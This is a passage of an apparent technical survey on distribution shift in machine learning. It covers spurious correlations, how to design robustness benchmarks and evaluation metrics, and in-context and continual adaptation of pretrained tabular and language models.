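ERM does badly when a strong spurious correlation reverses. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this for text in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals, one of which contributed mainly notes about high-risk patients. The classifier can learn to treat that hospital's abbreviations as evidence of drug abuse. If the hospital later sends notes about all its patients, the classifier will raise too many false alarms.

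The researchers selected training texts so that about 20% from one source and 80% from the other were positive, then reversed these proportions for the test. They measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of source and label:

| Method | Drug abuse | Patient deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
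| Discarding cases until source and label are unrelated | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

ERM never did nearly as well on the reversed data as on data like its training set at any point in training, so even using the test data to pick the best checkpoint would not have fixed the problem. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that careful ERM is always enough, although the researchers constructed the reversal and it may be more extreme than most real ones. The result offers little support for invariance training, since IRM gained only two points. Discarding cases worked better, but it requires knowing the source of every training text.

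Some recent results on tabular data are more favourable to causal ideas. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new inputs. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, inputs built by a rival method guided by correlations did worse than the original inputs. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) chooses sets of inputs that give a low average error and little variation in error between environments, and reports that they lead to better predictions in new environments.

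Neither result contradicts Nastl and Hardt, because neither method restricts a model to known causes. Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of the inputs per task and found none that clearly beat using all the inputs, except in ASSISTments. But 25 inputs have more than 33 million possible subsets, so a guided search could find good ones that a random sample misses.

### Letting a few labels decide

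Which inputs work best depends on the shift, and a few labelled cases from the new environment can help to choose. Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure for linear regression:

1. Fit a model to the old data for each candidate set of inputs, including the full set, and fit another model to half of the new labelled cases.
2. Discard the candidates whose predictions are too far from those of the model fitted to new cases. If none is left, use that model.
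3. Combine the remaining candidates using the other half of the new cases, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

With plenty of old data, the number of new labels needed to tell two candidates apart is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. In the example with four inputs, the errors of the full set and the set without X₃ differ by 0.83 when t is 3 and by 0.02 when t is 1.3, so the smaller shift requires about 40 times as many labels. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of new cases, which grows with the number of inputs.

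Kostin and colleagues prove that no procedure can reliably do better with fewer than about 1/Δ labels. But when Δ is small, choosing the wrong candidate reduces accuracy only slightly.

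## How should performance under shift be measured?

Part of the dispute over causal predictors is about the tests. A test measures a model's performance only under the shifts it includes, and the common benchmarks may omit the most harmful shifts.

### Four ways to set up a test

The most common design holds out one environment from training and tests on it, as DomainBed does. In Camelyon17, one of the ten real-world datasets in WILDS, the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and they differ from the training patches mainly in how that hospital stains and photographs its samples. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on this dataset. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, measured on held-out cases from the training hospitals, accuracy at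 the new hospital ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

A model's performance at one hospital held out of training doesn't show how it would do at another, so researchers usually hold out each environment in turn. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, call this a compromise, because most datasets have few environments. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the NICO++ benchmark of 200,000 images showed that earlier datasets had covered only a narrow range of shifts.

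Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, apply the same design to tables. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no tasks, and this table shows six of them, with the change in accuracy for a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees:

| What the model predicts | What differs in the test data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in an online tutor | school | −34.5 |
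| Repayment of a home-equity loan | estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance | disability status | −14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | type of insurance | −6.3 |
| Diabetes | race | −4.5 |
| Income | region | −1.3 |

These figures overstate the usual loss, because the researchers kept only tasks where accuracy changed significantly. None of the 19 methods they tested consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some robust methods lost less accuracy, but they started from a lower level. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure on its own. A model that falls from 75% to 74% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

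A split by time uses earlier data for training and later data for testing. In one task from the Wild-Time benchmark, a model classifies the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories. Topics, vocabulary and the popularity of each field can change between the training and test periods. This design comes closest to ordinary deployment, but it doesn't separate the causes of change, and a single cut-off date tests only one change from past to future. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates shows whether the result was typical.

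Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever group of test cases it handles worst. In Waterbirds, the standard example, if 95% of the images show a bird on its usual background, a model that gets 97% of those right and 50% of the others averages almost 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. The measure requires a group label for every test case, and small groups give noisy scores. With 50 images, chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about 7 points. The satellite task in WILDS also splits the data by time. Researchers train models on images from 2002 to 2013 and report their accuracy on the worst-performing world region in images from 2016 to 2018.

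Prequential evaluation tests a model on each new case in a stream before training it on that case. The score therefore reflects both the model and how it updates, whereas the other three designs usually test a model that no longer changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues used prequential evaluation on their 11 streams, and their results also show that a good score can easily be misleading.

### When a good score means little

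On the Electricity stream, neighbouring labels are often the same, so repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time. Naive Bayes was right 76.3% of the time on its own and 82.4% with the drift detector DDM. That six-point gain may not come from detecting drift, because frequent restarts also raise accuracy when neighbouring labels are similar. Naive Bayes without a detector reached 86.3% when it was restarted every 60 cases.

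The advantage depends on getting labels immediately. If the only pattern in the stream were the resemblance between neighbouring cases, repeating the label from ten cases earlier would be right only about 52% of the time. The baseline's accuracy also varies between streams, and on Rialto repeating the last label was almost never right.

Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

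$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

The chance level comes from how often the model predicts each class and how often each class occurs. A model that always predicts the majority class therefore gets a kappa of 0. On the Ozone stream, the two measures rank methods quite differently:

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 92.3% | 0 |
| Adaptive random forest | 92.3% | 3.9 |
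| Naive Bayes | 73.8% | 19.5 |
| Last label | 90.2% | 29.2 |

The forest's high accuracy came almost entirely from predicting the common class. The last-label rule had the highest kappa of all the methods on this stream, so kappa corrects for class imbalance but not for the similarity between neighbouring labels. A study of a stream therefore needs to include both majority-class and last-label baselines.

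That resemblance also causes *leakage*, where information from the test reaches the model during training. If researchers shuffle a stream and train on 80% of it, about 96% of the test cases have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A model can then score well by copying from neighbours, including later ones that would not exist in real use. Every training case should come before every test case, with a gap as long as the outcome takes to arrive. The veterans' risk score covers the next 90 days, so a model deployed on 1 January could learn only from patients scored by about 3 October. Scaling the inputs or selecting variables on the whole dataset also leaks information.

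Pretraining is another possible source of leakage. Most image models in these tests start from a network pretrained on a large set of labelled pictures, which may resemble the hidden environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, and testing on several environments.

Researchers can also leak information by choosing a model's settings on the target environment. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best score among them on 500 test cases will be about 74%. Using separate cases for the choice and the final score removes this bias, but the choice still relies on labels from an environment that is supposed to be new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

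Even a clean test can fail to show whether accuracy fell because the model is worse or because the new population is harder to predict. In TableShift, in-distribution accuracy and the change in the outcome's frequency together explain 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. A large drop in accuracy may therefore be mostly due to a different mix of outcomes, although methods designed for label shift did not eliminate the drop.

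### Accuracy on the line

If models learned many spurious correlations, those that fitted the training environments best should often do worse elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found the opposite. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. On many datasets, the points lay close to a line:

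$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{in}})+b$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% accuracy in distribution would have 69.1% out of distribution, a drop of 15 percentage points. A model with 97.7% in distribution would have 93.3% out of distribution, a drop of only 4.4 points.

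The line explained 98% of the variation in the satellite task and over 99% on several new test sets for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved the model along the line rather than off it. The pattern was weaker for wildlife photographs from new cameras, where the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17 or for some artificial corruptions.

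Gardner and colleagues report a similar trend for tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81. But they pooled 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others both before and after the shift. That alone produces a positive correlation, so the figure doesn't show that the better model for a given task stays better after the shift.

Many researchers concluded that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice and that improving ordinary accuracy is enough. Miller and colleagues were more careful, writing that it was unclear whether improving ordinary accuracy was the only or best way to improve accuracy under shift.

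Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies had tested too narrow a selection of models. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, with ten random seeds and for one to ten rounds of training. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the hospitals in the training data did worse at the new one. Adding models trained to rely on different features from each other made the trade-off clearer. The trade-off was no longer visible when the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions retrained for ten rounds.

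They found an inverse correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after the shift on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and the Wild-Time abstracts. Researchers usually choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy to avoid tuning on the target, but in such cases this misses the models that do best after the shift.

### What a test must contain to expose a shortcut

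Even where out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, the test may not penalize models for relying on spurious correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the test environment or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

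Coloured digits show why a small change isn't enough. Suppose one model uses only colour to predict the label and another uses only shape. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in training, while shape predicts it 75% of the time everywhere.

| How often colour matches the label in the test | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
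| 10% | 10% | 75% |

In the first two tests, the model that relies on the colour shortcut is more accurate in both training and testing, so a set of such models would show accuracy on the line. A model that relies on shape does better in the test only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

Measured performance also depends on the training environments. In experiments on Coloured MNIST, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a training environment, then tested on an environment where the correlation between colour and label was reversed. Accuracy on the reversed environment remained far below accuracy on the others when the added environment had the usual correlation, but the gap was much smaller when the added environment was also reversed.

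Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows the line doesn't meet them. They examined the leading datasets, including many from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show it. They call these benchmarks *misspecified* because they lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. A few datasets meet the conditions, and the researchers suggest building more from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

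Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this problem if most of that hospital's X-rays also came from treated patients, because the tubes would still be a good predictor there. The model would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most, so the test should use only X-rays taken before treatment.

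These benchmarks are "misspecified" only if their purpose is to test for spurious correlations. For a company that wants to know how a model will perform at an ordinary new hospital, a test where the correlations persist may be realistic. The audit shows that success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of robustness to harmful shifts, but it doesn't show how common such shifts are.

A similar objection applies to the 16-task comparison by Nastl and Hardt. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of its datasets where causal predictors had lost by the most. The relationship to the outcome changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, and hardly changed for many of the others. The inputs labelled causal were either not the true causes or subject to hidden confounding, so the data did not meet the assumptions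 under which causal predictors should win. In the paper's simulation, a causal predictor did better once the effect of the remaining inputs reversed. But those inputs contribute directly to the outcome in the simulation's equation, so the result shows that unstable inputs harm prediction whether or not they are causes.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked out-of-distribution tests for question answering against shortcuts the models were known to use. The tests differed greatly in how well they measured a model's robustness to those shortcuts.

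### Subsets where the relation reverses

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases where better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the same training environments.
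2. Record which test examples each model gets right.
3. Give every test example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the subset close to a chosen size.
4. Repeat for different sizes, and look for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

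The researchers use 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The table also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

| Test set | Size | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
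| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |

The share exceeded half the test set only for the chest X-rays. In three smaller image datasets, it was 30%, 25% and 6%. The researchers say that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, but the relation for hospital 5 is not reversed under that measure.

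Choosing examples after seeing the results would prove very little by itself. Suppose model A gets 600 of 1,000 test images right and a better model, B, gets 700. Both are right on 500, only A on 100, and only B on 200. If we remove the 200 that only B got right, A is right on 75% of the remaining 800 and B on 62.5%. The selection alone reverses the models' ranking on 80% of the original images, even if both models' errors were random.

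The separate test models guard against this, because if the errors were random, images chosen to make some models look bad would not have the same effect on others. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the test models had different architectures from those used for the selection. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept the positive correlation. So the selected examples share something that affects many models.

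The researchers divided the models in this way but not the images, so the results don't show that the relation would reverse for new patients unless someone can describe the subset well enough to recognise which patients belong to it. There is little evidence that anyone can. A group of less common pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. AI-written descriptions of the photographs were unreliable. Each subset is also the largest that a deliberate search could find, so its share of the dataset doesn't estimate how many people a better model would harm.

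A reversal can also occur without a spurious correlation. If a test image has the wrong label, more accurate models will disagree with that label more often. The chest X-ray collections followed different annotation guidelines, which could have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

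Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation was near zero on the most often misclassified examples, so difficulty or label noise can't explain the result. This control is weaker than it looks, because many of those sets probably contain only examples that every model got wrong, which leaves no differences between models to correlate. The correlation wasn't always near zero, though. Among the 5,000 hardest X-rays, it was −0.40. Vision-language models with no task-specific training provide better evidence. Their two accuracies were positively correlated on the selected examples, which would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong.

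### Measuring recovery

A model that keeps learning needs further measures, because average accuracy hides what happens after each change. Two basic ones are the depth of the fall and the time it takes to recover. The total number of extra errors combines them. Suppose two learners are right 90% of the time before a change and then recover at a steady rate:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
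| Depth of the fall | 30 points | 10 points |
| Time to recover | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
| Extra errors | 30 | 100 |
| Labels used over 2,000 cases | 2,000 | 200 |

A's performance falls further than B's, but A makes 70 fewer extra errors. It also uses 1,800 more labels, so it is the better choice only if preventing one error is worth at least 26 labels. If labels are expensive, B might be preferable, unless a brief fall of 30 points would be dangerous.

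The measured depth of a drop in accuracy depends on how many cases each accuracy figure covers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 50 cases and then recovers, the average over 500 cases that include those 50 falls only to 87%.

Recovery should be measured against the best accuracy possible after the shift, which may be lower than the old accuracy. When clinic B adopted a stricter definition of the disease, the accuracy of clinic A's rule fell from 80% to 59%, and the best possible rule reached only 71%. A learner that then reaches 68% has recovered 9 of the 12 points available, but only 9 of the 21 points lost from the original 80%. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy in real data, but researchers can estimate it by training a model on later cases from the new period and testing it on other cases from the same period.

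## Can pretrained models adapt from context or continued training?

Most of the learners described so far recover from a shift by changing their parameters. A pretrained model can also adapt with fixed parameters, through *in-context learning*, if its input contains examples from the new environment. TabPFN, used in some of the earlier experiments, predicts a new outcome from a set of labelled cases (its *context*) in a single pass through the network. A language model does something similar when its prompt contains a few solved examples.

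### Inferring the environment

Developers train TabPFN on millions of small synthetic datasets, each from a different random process. The network receives some labelled examples D and has to predict the outcome y of another input x. Many processes could have produced the same examples, so the lowest average loss comes from weighting each process e by its probability given those examples:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_e p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid D)$$

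This is Bayesian inference over the environments in the training data, and the trained network approximates it.

Suppose that half the clinics in training resembled clinic A, where 75% of patients with a positive test are ill, and half used the stricter definition, under which 40% are. Without any context, the best prediction for a positive test is 57.5%. If the context contains five patients with positive tests and only one of them is ill, the probability that the clinic uses the stricter definition rises to 95%, and the prediction falls to 42%. But if only 10% of patients with a positive test at a new clinic are ill, even a thousand examples can't bring the prediction below 40%, because no clinic in training had a lower rate.

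### A rule that switches midway

The relationship can also change partway through the context. Suppose a machine is faulty 90% of the time when its warning light is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Then a technician rewires the light, which reverses these figures. In training, the rewiring came after case 10, 11 and so on up to 20, all equally often. In a new sequence it comes after case 12, and every case has the outcome that the current wiring makes more likely. The Bayesian predictions are:

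| Cases seen since the rewiring | Chance that the next case follows the new wiring | Predicted chance of a fault if the light is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 80% |
| 1 | 61% | 41% |
| 2 | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | 99% | 10% |

A predictor that counted all 15 cases equally would still give 80% at the end. The Bayesian predictor switches quickly because its training included such reversals. If the technician instead rewired the light after case 5, the Bayesian predictor would keep basing its predictions on the old wiring until case 10, however many errors it made, because no training sequence changed that early.

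Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn this calculation. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which one linear rule replaced another after one of examples 10 to 20. On 5,000 test sequences with a change after example 12, the network's error closely followed that of exact Bayesian averaging over the possible change points. Networks given the exact time of the change in advance avoided the large errors that the others made just after it. These networks also learned to use the old examples instead of ignoring them when the new rule was roughly the reverse of the old one.

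Knowing the date of a change can help on real data too. Dudley and colleagues used a pretrained model to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand. Giving the model the time to or from a known policy change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, without retraining.

### Context without labels

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) uses unlabelled inputs as context. Its method, *in-context risk minimisation* (ICRM), repeatedly picks a training environment, draws a sequence of cases from it, and trains a transformer to predict each label from that case's input and the earlier inputs in the sequence. At test time, the context grows as new inputs arrive.

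With no context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as ERM's. With a long enough context from a training environment, it approaches the best predictor for that environment, provided the context identifies whatever matters about the environment. The guarantee covers new environments only if they are close enough to the training environments. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the context can help only if a single input doesn't already reveal the environment.

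The table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments, by the number of unlabelled images in the context:

| Task | What changes | ERM | ICRM, 0 images | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Rotated digits | angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
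| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet-C) | image corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The first two tasks show adaptation. Other characters by the same writer help to identify an ambiguous one, and accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.8% to 70.6%. But on Camelyon17, ICRM did best with no context, so its advantage came from training rather than from adapting to the new hospital. It did equally well on that task when Gupta and colleagues trained it on contexts that mixed the hospitals. The 23-point gain over ERM is hard to interpret because ordinary models' accuracy at that hospital varies so widely.

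Unlabelled context also can't distinguish two shifts that change the inputs in the same way, a limitation Zuo and Wang proved for choosing inputs.

### Training on causal models that change

Ordinary TabPFN learns from synthetic datasets whose process stays constant. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a version on processes that change:

1. Generate a random structural causal model, and choose some of its variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
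2. Select a few causal links to change over time.
3. Generate a second random causal model that takes the time as its input and outputs the changes in the strength of those links.
4. Draw data at several points in time, and train the network to predict outcomes in later periods from labelled examples in earlier ones.

The second model can make several links change together, as real mechanisms often do. Because the outcome and the changing links occupy random positions in the graph, the training data include covariate, label and concept shift. Training used about 31 million such datasets. In use, the network receives the time of each case and can continue a trend into the future.

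Helli and colleagues tested it on eight synthetic and ten real datasets, predicting later periods from earlier ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The best competing method differs between rows.

| | Best rival | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, synthetic data | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| AUROC, synthetic data | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Calibration error, synthetic data | 0.164 | 0.126 |
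| Accuracy, real data | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUROC, real data | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error, real data | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains were much smaller on real data, where the difference in AUROC was well within the margin of error. The synthetic datasets had stronger shifts on average, and their changes were probably easier to extrapolate.

Two later studies reached different results. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 14 datasets and found that it lowered accuracy on shifted data by 1.4 points on average. It made results worse on Waterbirds and two other image collections, but those three have no natural order in time, so they are poor tests of a model trained to continue trends.

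*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis et al., 2026) reports a more relevant test on nine drifting streams. Each pretrained model used the most recent labelled cases as its context and predicted every case before its label arrived.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on drifting data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1.64 billion | not reported | 86.9% |
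| TabICL v2 | 28 million | no | 86.0% |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 26 million | yes | 83.8% |
| TabPFN v1 | 26 million | no | 80.5% |
| Adaptive random forest | – | – | 79.1% |

The two TabPFN versions have the same size and architecture, so training on drift probably accounts for most of the 3.3-point difference between them. The gain came mainly from three of the nine streams. TabICL v2 did better than both without such training, which suggests that improving the general design can matter more. The comparison doesn't seem to include a model that combines the improved design with training on drift.

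Lourenço, Gama and Xing had already reported in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) that TabPFN with a sliding memory beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees on drifting data. Verma and colleagues found that keeping the latest cases worked about as well as more elaborate ways of choosing which cases to keep. On a stream with abrupt drift, TabICL v2 did slightly better with 500 cases than with 1,000, probably because the larger memory held more outdated cases. The pretrained models also recovered faster than most stream learners after the first abrupt change. But TabFM took 167 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, while the forest took 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, because TabFM processes its whole context again for each prediction.

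### When a rule changes during a conversation

The *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* measures how people respond when a hidden rule changes. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number and learn only whether each match was correct. After several correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that all the language models it tested were much less accurate than people on this test and did not improve with more turns under the same rule. By March 2026, however, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh had reported in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that the best models matched or exceeded the human range when they received the cards as text. When the cards were images, the weaker models often stopped following a correct rule they had found, or returned to one that feedback had ruled out. The human comparison group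 had only 11 people, and the two studies used different versions of the test.

When learned associations reverse, a learner can relearn each one separately or infer that all of them have changed. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, designed a task that distinguishes these two responses. A participant learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, and then all four correct answers reverse without notice. After one error, a participant who infers the reversal can immediately answer correctly for the other three words.

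Language models got the next word right about 80% of the time, and people over 90%, in sessions that the researchers classified as showing inference. These figures overstate typical performance, because the researchers classified sessions by accuracy on that same word. Only 16.2% of the open-weight models' sessions met the criterion, and accuracy on that word across all their sessions was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models met the criterion more often. After fine-tuning on similar tasks with other words and orders, the share of sessions meeting the criterion rose to 76.1% and accuracy rose to 77%, so a short period of extra training can teach a model to adapt better from context.

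Agents face a harder version of this problem when they can choose among several tools. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave language models three groups of tools that did the same job and silently changed which group worked. The table covers the 25 turns after a switch to a group that had never worked before:

| Model | Calls that went to the working group | Turns that left it out | Tasks completed |
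|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 23% | 57% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks because it usually called the working group, but it also kept calling groups that had stopped working. The other models more often settled into a fixed routine that omitted the working group.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change. With the instruction, it rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for gpt-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for deepseek-v4-pro, but hardly changed for the other two models. The first two models could therefore use the feedback, but did not do so consistently without the instruction.

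### When the world changes after training

A language model's parameters reflect the text it was trained on. If a company appoints a new chief executive a month after training, the model will still associate the company with the old one. *Retrieval* addresses this by searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. The parameters stay the same, and an operator can update the collection at any time.

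Retrieval fails if the search returns outdated material. Articles about a company's old and new chief executives may match a question equally well, and the older ones may be more numerous. *TabDivER* (2026) describes the same problem in tables as "retrieval drift", where rows with similar inputs have different labels because the relationship between inputs and labels has changed over time. Selecting more varied past rows helped TabPFN v2, which has room for only a small context, but could harm a model that already chose rows well, because it added irrelevant ones.

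How often the context needs updating depends on the task. When Verma and colleagues refreshed TabICL's context every 1,000 cases instead of after every case, its accuracy at identifying households from their electricity use fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. Its accuracy at predicting rain fell only from 81.8% to 80.8%.

*Continued pretraining* instead updates the parameters by training on newer text. It suits changes that affect many answers at once, such as a new version of a programming language, but it can cause *forgetting*. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, with a = 1 and b = 0. It correctly predicts 1 for the old input (1, 0). A new example has input (1, 1) and target 3. Gradient descent on that example alone changes both parameters equally, to a = 2 and b = 1. The new prediction is then correct, but the prediction for the old input is now 2, even though a = 1 and b = 2 would have fit both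 examples.

Mixing old examples into the new training data, known as *replay*, would lead to that solution. But replay also preserves any outdated facts in the old examples, so developers have to decide which old material still applies.

*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. One cause is that units become inactive. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, wx + b), with w = 1 and b = −2. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is always zero. Small changes to w and b don't affect the output, so gradient descent leaves them as they are, and the unit stays inactive even if it would help fit later data. As more units become inactive over a long series of changes, fewer remain for learning. Engineers can check for this by training a fresh network on the same new data. If the fresh one learns better, they can reset the inactive units in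 the old one. Testing accuracy on old tasks would not reveal the problem, because it can stay high while the network learns new tasks badly.

### Does scale remove spurious correlations?

As in the earlier examples, more data of the same kind don't stop ERM from using a spurious correlation, though more varied data can.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had gotten wrong and looked for errors caused by misleading features, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. To confirm that a feature was misleading, they generated ten images with it and ten without it. They kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points, which left 124 questions.

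| Model | Original questions | New images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
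| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best of the 15 models scored 37.9% on the original questions, below random guessing. This is partly due to how the questions were selected, particularly for GPT-4o, because they were drawn from its errors. The new images are a fairer test of o3, which was not used to select questions, and it still scored 35 points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

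The larger Llama and Qwen models had no clear advantage over the smaller ones on the misleading images. With only 124 questions, differences of a few points on the original set could be due to chance. Much stronger models have appeared since June 2025, when all these models were scored, so we can't tell from these scores whether current models still depend on such features.

Warning the model about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on generated images for some correlations and tested it on questions about others, its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, although each test set had only about 25 questions. Its overall performance fell by 14%, which the researchers take as a sign that it had relied on the same shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.

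## What changes when the learner acts on its environment?

An agent, meaning a learner that chooses actions, can experiment to find out what has changed, while a model that only predicts has to rely on the data it is given. But an agent's actions also determine which data it receives, so it can cause distribution shift itself.

### Changes by the agent and changes by the environment

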